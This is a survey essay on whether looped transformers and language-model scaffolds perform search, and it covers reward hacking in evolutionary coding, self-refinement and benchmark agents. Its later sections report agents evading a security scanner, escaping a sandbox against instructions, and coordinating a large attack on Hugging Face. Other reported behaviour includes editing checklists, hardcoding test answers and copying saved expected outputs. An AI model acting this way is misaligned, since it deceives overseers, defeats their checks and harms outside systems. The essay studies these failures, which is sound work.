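The direction in which scores change between passes is also useful. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) subtract the scores after the first pass from those after the last, then add a multiple of the difference to the last scores. This moves the prediction further in the direction it was already moving. It raised the larger Ouro reasoning model from 61.9% to 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, without any new training. We might expect this gain if later passes strengthen a preference that the first pass left too weak, but a search that had nearly finished could also produce it.

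### Changing answers in Huginn

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a looped language model searches. Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 questions with four possible answers and read out its probabilities after each of 30 passes. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, each readout shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. They repeated every question with 25 different orders of the options.

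Typically, the probability was spread over the options at first, then one option took the lead, and the model either kept it or switched. Asked what starfish are, given that they are not fish, Huginn first ranked "fish" highest and later switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes before another led for at least three and became the final answer. Backtracking occurred in 32% of runs. The model also took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When no option was correct, it stayed uncertain for all 30 passes.

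This is evidence that Huginn's preferred answer can improve during a run, but several features of the experiment weaken the case that the model is searching. The question supplied all four candidate answers. A probability spread over four options may mean only that the model has not yet worked anything out, just as the infinities in the grid meant only that no route had arrived yet. A single estimate that moves gradually from one answer to another would also count as backtracking. Cui and Ye changed the questions but never the model's internal state, so they could not test whether the abandoned answer had been competing with the final one.

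When Huginn backtracked, it ended on the correct answer only 52% of the time. Cui and Ye report that runs with backtracking were 34% more accurate than the rest, which means the rest were right about 39% of the time if the gain is relative. This comparison doesn't show that backtracking caused the higher accuracy, because the questions on which Huginn backtracks may differ from the others.

In 72% of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so one third would be a fairer baseline. The pattern is still clear and fits a model that makes a quick association first and corrects it later.

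### Guesses in small recursive models

Repeated layers are easier to study on puzzles, because puzzles have definite solutions and tiny networks can solve them. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and that its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, scored 44.6% with 5 to 7 million parameters.

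HRM has two modules, each with its own state. The low-level module updates its state several times, then the high-level module updates its state once, and the cycle repeats. Several cycles make a *segment*, after which the model can stop or continue, up to 16 segments. The Tiny Recursive Model uses one network in place of the two modules. In the pseudocode in *Less is More* (2025), the network revises a working state six times, then uses that state to revise the current answer once. Over three such cycles, the network is applied 21 times.

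The second state seems to matter more for training than for hierarchical reasoning. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a plain version with one state reached over 99% accuracy on its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% on new ones. It argues that the slowly changing answer state prevents overfitting. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes the other state as a scratchpad for improving the current guess. In both accounts, the model keeps revising a single answer and has no separate place for competing answers.

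*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examined HRM on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from segment to segment. On individual puzzles, it usually dropped a little, stayed flat for a long time, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it. The average was smooth because the sudden drops happened at different times on different puzzles.

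They traced these plateaus to false fixed points, which are states that attract the model but correspond to wrong solutions. In one example, they started the model from many places between a false fixed point and the true one, and it moved to whichever was nearer. It found the solution in one or two segments when it started near the true one, but stayed trapped for many segments or forever when it started near the false one. This could not happen in a linear loop with a spectral radius below 1, where every starting point leads to the same fixed point.

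Ren and Liu also counted rule violations, with two 5s in the same row, for example, adding one to the count. The false fixed point in their example was a shallow low point in this count, so the model had to pass through states with slightly more violations to reach the true solution. This resembles an optimiser stuck in a local optimum, but Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises violations.

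HRM does not always keep a correct answer. When Ren and Liu gave it easy puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it kept the solution about 75% of the time. It sometimes failed a puzzle with a single empty cell. The model had trained only on very hard puzzles, and adding easier copies of them to the training set removed the problem. Testing for a fixed point only on hard puzzles would not have revealed this failure, because HRM kept every solution it found on those.

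Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning. They found no sign of a strategy for leaving the false solutions it visits, and it often never leaves them, although a false solution that it does leave could be a candidate it has rejected.

The program they wrote around the model performs a more convincing search. They ran HRM on versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, and used several saved versions of the network. They discarded runs in which the model never halted on its own and took a majority vote among the rest. Relabelling alone raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, and adding the saved versions and the easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9%. This procedure generates candidates, filters them and selects one. The selection takes place in a few lines of ordinary code, so inspecting the network would not reveal it.

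Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, conclude instead that the model performs what they call constraint-aware iterative refinement. On Sudoku, setting the high-level state to zero lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points at the first segment and by 26.0 at the last. Moving a later state into an earlier segment helped slightly. Inserting the state from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the given digits. These results show that the state holds a solution in progress, but they are averages, which Ren and Liu found can hide sudden jumps.

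On mazes, the route was largely settled after the first update and was held in the low-level state. Replacing this state, from the fifth segment on, with one from another maze invalidated 43% to 56% of the valid paths.

Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether HRM uses the information that probes can find in it. At the final step, probes could read rule violations, path validity and similar facts with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions they used had no more effect than removing random ones. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing probe directions usually changed the route. A probe that detects broken Sudoku rules is therefore not enough to show that HRM has an evaluator that acts on them.

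### Branches in continuous thoughts

A related method loops through the context instead of the layers. In ordinary chain of thought, the model chooses one token at each step. *Coconut*, a method for training continuous chain of thought, instead feeds the model's last internal state back in as the next input. This state could hold several branches of a search at once, which researchers call *superposition*. *MUX* (2026) describes a proof that a two-layer transformer can explore a graph this way, with all the points at the current distance in a single vector. It is an existence proof, like the one for reachability in looped transformers.

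Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether models do this in practice. They began with Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds the model a probability-weighted mixture of token representations. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, replacing a mixture with its most likely token left the internal states almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.996 out of 1. But the mixtures were already close to single tokens, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a blend of 96% one token and 4% another. The experiment therefore shows mainly that Soft Thinking rarely gives the model real alternatives, and it is weaker evidence about what the model would do with them.

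Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, an artificial task that gives a web of statements such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories an object belongs to. Its designers meant it to reward exploring several paths. The researchers fine-tuned four existing language models and then removed the continuous thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them. Probing showed that the final answer was already dominant before the first thought, because the models had learned a shortcut that did not need the loop.

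Small models trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task were different:

| Number of layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with continuous thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy without them | 13.8% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

These models clearly depend on the loop. Their thoughts also gave weight to the correct next point and to other possible ones, as expected under superposition. This is some of the better evidence that a language-model architecture can hold several candidates in parallel, although it comes from small networks with a vocabulary of 40 tokens.

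Even a visible spread over candidates may not be a search. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) re-examines the reported breadth-first search in Coconut and argues that such patterns are not enough to identify the mechanism. A stronger test changes the problem and then the state. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) does this with pairs of eight-step problems that differ only by a swap of connections at a chosen depth, which reverses the answer. If the loop advances one connection at a time, an early swap should affect the states sooner than a late one.

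This pattern was clear in a design that passes its thoughts through a bottleneck, and less clear in a design without one. In the bottleneck model, transplanting a state from one problem into its partner could also redirect the answer. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* concludes that this model may perform a "soft" forward search. The transplants are good evidence that the model works through the problem step by step and uses the result, but a model that followed only one chain could respond the same way.

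### Stopping rules and training for alternatives

Ouro has a learned rule for when to stop. After each pass, a gate gives the probability of stopping there if it hasn't stopped already, and the model stops once the accumulated probability reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after each of the next two, the total rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 ends the loop after two passes, and a threshold of 0.7 ends it after three. In the last phase of training, Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to continue when another pass would noticeably improve the prediction. The gate therefore predicts whether another pass will help, without comparing two answers.

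Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that gates of this kind usually determine both when the loop stops and how strongly training corrects each pass. They trained small looped transformers on arithmetic modulo 23, with expressions of up to ten operations and at most six passes. Some models had gates, while others gave each pass a fixed weight in training and had a stopping rule added only afterwards. In the models without gates, stopping once the model's confidence was high enough often worked at least as well as a learned gate. In the released Ouro models, the trained gate was competitive with such simple rules but not always the best choice.

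Ordinary training also does little to make a looped model produce alternatives, because it rewards only the final prediction or trains every pass toward the same answer. *Best-of-Depth* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the passes as a set of candidates, so different passes can match different valid solutions. One task was to complete a partial arrangement of queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, which usually has several solutions. The method covered 91.0% of the solutions, compared with 45.8% when training scored only the last pass. The same architecture can therefore produce many more alternatives when training rewards them. The objective rewards finding solutions but not choosing between them, so a search would still need a way to choose.

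## Experiments with language models called in a loop

A scaffold can select between candidates just by comparing two numbers, and this is enough to turn undirected changes into a fast search.

### Propose, score, keep

Suppose a program hides a string of 20 bits and reports how many bits of each guess are right. Random guessing takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) tries on average. A much better procedure starts from a random string, then repeatedly flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change unless the score falls.

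A random starting string has about ten wrong bits. When i bits are wrong, a random flip corrects one of them with probability i/20, so the next improvement takes 20/i flips on average. From ten wrong bits, the total is

*20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 ≈ 59.*

Ten of these flips correct a wrong bit. The other 49 or so spoil a right one, and the program undoes them.

The proposed flips are random throughout and don't depend on the hidden string, so all the direction comes from the score. The score must reward partial progress. If the program reported only whether the whole guess was right, the loop would keep every flip and wander at random, needing more than a million flips on average.

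If the scoring program has the wrong value for bit 7, the same loop makes proposals as random as before but ends with a perfect score and a wrong bit. This is the simplest case of *reward hacking*, in which a score rises while the thing it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

Selection can also make a rare fault common. Suppose one in 1,000 answers from a model exploits a mistake in the scorer and gets the top score. Someone who reads a few dozen answers will probably never see an exploit, but a program that draws 1,000 answers and returns the best-scoring one will return an exploit about 63% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an optimiser can concentrate on an evaluator's weakness without representing it.

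Wahi also cites a limit on how far this kind of selection can move a model's outputs from their usual distribution. With n draws, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws. This limit offers little protection if the exploit is already close to the model's normal behaviour.

### Searches written in the scaffold

Some scaffolds contain a search that someone wrote on purpose. The best-known examples are FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The scaffold keeps a population of programs, picks some of the better-scoring ones and prompts a language model to modify them. It then runs the new programs, and an evaluator, usually ordinary code supplied by the user, scores each one. The highest scorers become the basis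 for the next round. The model calls produce the candidates, and the scaffold stores the population outside the model as the search's memory.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. They usually ran it in a "search mode", in which each program in the population is itself a search. A program might get 100 seconds to improve the best construction found so far, and it is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly tries millions of candidates.

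Programs that explore broadly may score best early in a run, while programs that make fine adjustments may score best later. The final result often comes from a chain of these specialised programs. This division of labour arises because the evaluator always measures improvement on the best result so far, and it isn't planned in any single model call.

Using a stronger model in the loop doesn't always give better results. On one problem, runs with a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as runs with an expensive one. However, a run that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used cheap models too. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas are worse on average but more varied, which gives the loop a wider range of ideas to select from.

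Users of AlphaEvolve often run into faults in their own evaluators. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, one user describes a run that defined a new type of list with a different meaning of "length". *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a subtler case, in which the goal was a function whose value falls as a geometric object becomes simpler. Some early candidates instead used time-dependent signals that the scoring program had left in their input, such as a count of certain objects created so far. Redesigning the scoring took more time than any other part of the project. In both cases the trick was in readable code, so someone who knew the function's purpose could find the trick by reading the winning program.

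### What the edits contribute

The winning program doesn't show how the loop arrived at it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 complete runs of four evolutionary frameworks, using five language models and 16 tasks drawn from mathematical constructions and programming contests. Each run lasted 100 rounds. A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed well overall with labels that people assigned without seeing the model's.

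The most common type of edit changed numerical constants. Edits that reorganised the algorithm were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about one and a half times as high. Edits that added an outside library seemed to do even better, but there were only 104 of them, and the model labelled only this type unreliably.

Most of the edits in a run were on branches that did not lead to its best program, much as the 20-bit loop undoes most of its flips. The median chain from the starting program to the best one was six edits long for mathematics and four for contest problems. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. Some of these repeats may be trivial, since short lines such as a closing bracket recur in any program. Still, their share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues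 suggest showing the model the lines that were deleted earlier in its lineage.

They also tested how much a breakthrough depends on one lucky call. They took 36 calls that had produced a new best score in a run and sent the model each prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the replays typically recovered 76% of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from the prompt, which the loop had assembled from earlier results. The rest came from a lucky sample, which selection then preserved.

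Much of the later progress on the mathematical tasks may not have needed a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their constants, using a standard optimiser and 24 evaluations. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run.

Researchers rescored the programs for the contest problems with private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, the public score improved under two frameworks, but the private score rose by 1,606 rating points under one and fell by 1,610 under the other.

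### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix on an earlier study by Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, which measured how often this happens. Three models from late 2025 each worked for 100 steps on 43 GPU routines and ten contest problems. At every step the model proposed an edit, the scaffold ran a public evaluation, and a tree search chose which version to continue from. For the GPU routines, the public score was the speed of the routine by itself, while the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it.

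In 73.8% of the GPU optimisations and 46.8% of the contest ones, the public score improved but the private score didn't. On the GPU tasks, the share rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" broadly, to cover all of these cases. For example, a routine could run faster by itself but make no difference to training because training spends little time on it. Part of the rise over time also has an innocent explanation, since a task can count as a hack only after its public score has improved, and more tasks will have improved by step 100. Whatever the reason, the figures show that a rising public score was a poor guide to real progress in these loops.

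*SpecBench* extends the comparison to 30 larger programming tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. A coding agent works on the program, and an outer loop decides which version the agent continues from. The candidates are whole programs, the memory is the set of saved versions, and the evaluator is a set of visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features in ways that the written specification already requires.

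Every model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests. The difference between visible and hidden pass rates was larger on larger programs. The 90th percentile of this difference rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues compared a tree search, a simple chain of revisions, and a chain that keeps the best version so far, and found that none was consistently safest. With Claude Code, the difference was 43 to 48 points under all three. Longer searches didn't reliably reduce the difference either.

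The clearest case comes from a task to write a C compiler. At one step, the Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The tree search selected this table over a genuine compiler from an earlier step in the same run, which had 7,900 lines of code and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

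Anyone who read the call that wrote the table would have recognised the trick. But that call did not determine the outcome, because the scaffold could have kept the genuine compiler instead. The scaffold kept the table after comparing two scores, 97 and 53, and its code worked exactly as its programmers intended.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. A more common failure was *feature isolation*, in which each part works by itself but the parts don't work together. One database program handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups in separate pieces of code. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't use columns that came from a join. A reviewer who inspected each call or feature separately might find nothing wrong, and the visible tests had the same limitation.

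Feature isolation probably shouldn't count as reward hacking, because an agent that honestly tried to build the whole database and failed at the hardest part would produce the same scores. Zhao and colleagues say that such failures aren't deliberate. They also used a different test suite to test a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, even though nobody had optimised it against either set. Its main fault was accepting invalid programs, which its own test suite had never covered.

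Adding feature combinations to the visible tests reduced the difference from 35 points to 9 for the database but increased it by 25 points for the compiler. Some agents apparently lacked only the right feedback, while others couldn't do the task. The SpecBench measure therefore reflects both exploitation of the tests and incompetence, so the lookup table is better evidence of exploitation than any average.

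### Essays revised for a judge

In all these loops, a programmer wrote the rule that keeps one candidate and drops another. A loop can also consist only of feedback and revision. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled experiment with such a loop in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. A language model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the same model acting as author rewrote it. The loop ran five times per essay, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles.

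Each new draft replaced the last regardless of its score, so the scaffold did no selection. The score could affect the next draft only as text in the author's prompt. By the strict definition this isn't a search, though it may be optimisation in Flint's broad sense. The author's calls supplied the candidates, the judge's calls evaluated them, and the shared dialogue served as the memory.

Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same written criteria. Three people scored each draft, and nobody saw two drafts of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. Over the five rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's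 scores were still too high, but by the end they moved in the same direction as the human scores.

A second judge used the same model and criteria, but it saw one essay at a time, without the dialogue, and had no influence on later drafts. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. Checking single outputs therefore did detect the problem, which the judge with access to the history failed to do.

This complicates Pan and colleagues' explanation. They suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so revision moves the essay towards text that both wrongly rate as good. If that were the whole explanation, the second judge should have overrated the essay too. The inflation must depend on the dialogue in some way.

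Seeing earlier drafts and its own advice may simply bias a judge towards rating the next draft as better. Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and the judge could each see one or three earlier rounds. Scores diverged clearly from human ratings when both saw the same number, and most when both saw three. The divergence was not statistically significant when the numbers differed. This bias alone doesn't predict that pattern, because a judge that sees three rounds should give inflated scores however many the author sees. But with 23 essays per setting, the lack of significance is weak evidence that there was no divergence.

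Any single call in this loop would look like a plausible rewrite or a plausible review with a high score. A reader could detect the inflation only by comparing the review scores with a score from outside the dialogue.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma 3 model on school maths problems, with a judge that could not see the correct answers. After one round of training, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose in three of five runs, for example from 65% to 81%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24%. A judge from a different model family also accepted many more wrong solutions, so in this case the solutions themselves had become more misleading. Replacing the judge with a model that solved each problem without seeing the proposed solution kept the accepted share almost equal to the correct share.

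That experiment changed the model's weights, so the memory was no longer in the text. Feedback can also accumulate in a prompt that later runs reuse. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The prompt was readable, but Wahi notes that this does not make the model's behaviour transparent.

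### Rewards and reflections in one context

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models a reward they could raise only by cheating. In one task, the model could edit a checklist to mark research work as complete when it had not done it. After each attempt, the scaffold reported the reward and, if it was low, prompted the model to reflect on how to do better. The next attempt followed in the same context window, and the loop stopped once the reward was high enough. In this search, the attempts were the candidates, the context window was the memory, a fixed reward function was the evaluator, and the stopping rule made the selection.

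In 10,000 separate single attempts, gpt-4o-mini never edited the checklist. With feedback and reflection, it did so in 2% of runs. Repeated attempts alone could hardly explain this, because if each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance, ten independent attempts would succeed in only about 0.1% of runs. Other models went from rates just above zero on single attempts to rates of up to 97%.

These results are a strong warning against testing a model only from a fresh context. They are weaker evidence of how often models would cheat in ordinary use, because honest work could never earn a high reward in these tasks. Reflection alone never led to success on the most extreme task, in which the model could rewrite its own reward function.

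Reading the calls one by one could have worked quite well for detecting deception here. In a transcript from McKee-Reid and colleagues, the model first reports honestly that the checklist is incomplete. It then plans to deceive in its reflection and follows that plan in its second attempt. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, and the model had already received some training on similar but easier tasks. In many other runs, its reasoning was less openly deceptive, and sometimes it was trying to help by completing the remaining work, although the prompt said it was too late for that.

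Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested seven newer agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents had to build statistical models that predict a target from a table of numbers. Their instructions were to edit their solution, score it on a public test, log the result, and repeat until time ran out. No scaffold enforced this loop, so each agent decided when to evaluate and what to keep. The log and the solution file served as memory, and a fixed program scored the solutions.

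Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the training data and the public test contained readings from the same sources, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting the reading. Language-model judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the prompt lowered the rate by only 6.2 points on average.

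One of the tasks matches the 20-bit example almost exactly. Each label is set by a fair coin flip, so nothing in the data can predict it. The smallest version has 100 samples, 20 of which form the public test, and the evaluator reports how many of those 20 labels the agent got right. On average, an agent that changed one prediction at a time would reach a perfect public score after about 59 evaluations and would still get only half of the hidden labels right.

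Agents rarely submitted solutions of this kind. The judges found reward hacking in 16.3% of runs on the coin-flip task, compared with 72.5% and 82.5% on the other two, where an agent could recognise the shortcut and write it down in one edit. In most runs that both judges classed as hacking, the agent's writing showed that it knew about the shortcut or doubted its method. Kimi K2.5 was the main exception. BaitBench is therefore better evidence that current agents will take a shortcut they can see than that repetition discovers one. It compares different instructions but not numbers of attempts, so it can't show how much the loop adds.

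A sequence of ordinary actions can also lead to an exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports benchmark runs in which agents listed a directory, found saved results from earlier evaluations, read the expected answer in them and copied it. The agents scored 100% on 47 cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no tools and no saved results. Listing a directory is harmless in most contexts, but one agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly. A reader could have recognized the exploit from that statement without knowing the earlier steps.

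### Changing who scores and what they see

If a loop's direction comes from its evaluator, adding a second opinion might improve it. In the study of GPU routines and contest problems, Zhao and colleagues tried having the model review its own run for signs of reward hacking. The review went into later prompts but did not change the scores or the selection rule. The table gives the percentage of optimisations that they classed as hacking:

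| When the model reviewed its run | GPU routines | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with probability 0.10 | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step, with probability 0.15 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with probability 0.20 | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of these differences are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason a review should help at 0.15 but not at 0.10 or 0.20. The last row is more interesting because the same trigger appeared to help on one kind of task and harm on the other. In every row, the tree search still favored the version with the higher public score.

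Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, changed the score used for selection. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², a research agent improves code using public scores. An outer loop rewrites the agent itself and keeps a rewrite only if the agent's final solutions do better on private data. The inner agent never sees these private scores. The outer loop's candidates are whole agents, and its memory is the collection of earlier agents with their grades.

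Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on GPU tasks, which had not been used in the selection. The rate of reward hacking had fallen from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent the company's engineers developed over two years. The outer loop never measured reward hacking. A plausible explanation is that agents that overfit their public scores get poor private grades, so selection removes the habits that lead to overfitting.

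This result is a counterexample to the idea that more selection always means more exploitation. But it is based on agents from one long run, and it comes from the company that develops the agent. An outer loop that consults private scores a hundred times can also start to overfit to them. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, where it matched or beat the engineers' version.

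A loop can also revise its own evaluator. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, built a search for programs that solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle. Some model calls wrote new solvers and others wrote new scoring functions. The scaffold combined the scoring functions by a weighted vote, giving more weight to those that tended to agree with the others. The combined archive contained 414 solvers and 42 scoring functions.

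Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the scoring functions share, since their agreement increases their weight. Zhang and colleagues added another model call that could occasionally adjust the weights. They compared versions of the system by the largest puzzle size at which the search found a solver that succeeded more than half the time. All versions started from 453 variables. The full system reached 1,280. A single fixed scoring function based on expert knowledge reached 2,560 in one run and only 640 in another. Two fixed functions chosen as examples of bad scoring made no progress, although those runs were shorter.

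The experiment had too few runs to establish that a changing evaluator is better than a good fixed one, but a changing evaluator does make the loop harder to inspect in advance. In the 20-bit example, someone who reads the scoring program knows where the loop will end. In this experiment, the scoring functions that decide between solvers late in the run don't exist when it begins, and each one's weight depends on functions that other calls have yet to write.

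## Records of deployed tool-using agents

In the experiments on model-calling loops, researchers knew what the evaluator measured and could rerun the loop with one part changed. An agent deployed on live computer systems leaves only a record, and the company that ran it usually decides which parts to publish. These records are still worth studying because the loops in them can run for days and change things other people use.

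Like Codex, these agents repeat a cycle of reading the context, choosing an action and observing the result. Besides editing files, they can leave messages and public posts, which later steps or other agents may read. They can also encounter outside text that their users did not write, some of which reads like instructions.

### Persistence in a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which the company had released to a limited group of its staff. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It had been instructed to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public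 code repository. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, that let it submit the entry.

A reviewer who saw only the submission would have seen a normal contest entry. They would also have needed to see the instruction about Slack to recognise it as a violation. By contrast, any one of the attempts to leave the sandbox would probably have looked suspicious by itself.

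Earlier models gave up on this part of the task. The agent largely decides when to return control to the user, so a more persistent model in effect has a different stopping rule. Suppose each attempt to leave a sandbox had a 1% chance of success. An agent that stopped after five attempts would get out about 5% of the time, and one that made 200 attempts would get out about 87% of the time, although no single attempt would be more dangerous. Real attempts also build on what earlier ones revealed, so this calculation probably understates the effect of persistence.

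OpenAI uses another case to argue that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its problem. An automatic scanner blocked the attempt, and the model reworked it until the scanner no longer detected it. The model wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Anyone who read one of those steps together with its reasoning could have caught the workaround. The case is therefore good evidence against automatic checks that cover only the action, but weaker evidence against per-step inspection in general.

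The post also reports that OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions as a run grew longer, so a model could follow a restriction early on and break it later. Tests on short runs would miss this problem. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that reviews runs in progress and can pause them and alert the user.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no rates and notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour. It also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. But it had changed the model's training as well as the monitoring, so this doesn't show how much the monitor contributed.

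### A search spread over hundreds of agents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later described such behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents were not in public use, but the systems they entered were live. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

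*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents could not pass honestly, as in the checklist experiment.

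The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of others on a shared internal service for installing software, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The board carried state forward and outlasted the agents. When a technical reset returned an agent to an earlier point, the agent lost its memory of recent work, but its messages remained on the board. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then assigned work to others, and 9 out of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that originated with it.

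This activity fits the strict definition of search quite well. The messages described several plans for getting a passing score, including changing the test software, altering the records of agents' actions and interfering with the scoring. Agents tried these plans and reported the results. When one agent reported a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board working on the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The selection happened because hundreds of agents read the same report and changed what they were doing, whereas in the programming experiments a scaffold compared scores and picked a winner.

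Some actions make sense only as part of this larger search. Agents with little budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. These experiments were useful only if another agent read the results.

### An evaluator that did not exist

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. They had a language model classify the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified the main motive as understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully and consider the two motives hard to separate.

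Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out answers that would pass. Most did not rely on them, because the benchmark's published description had led them to expect that the scorer would also read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, a check OpenAI did not run.

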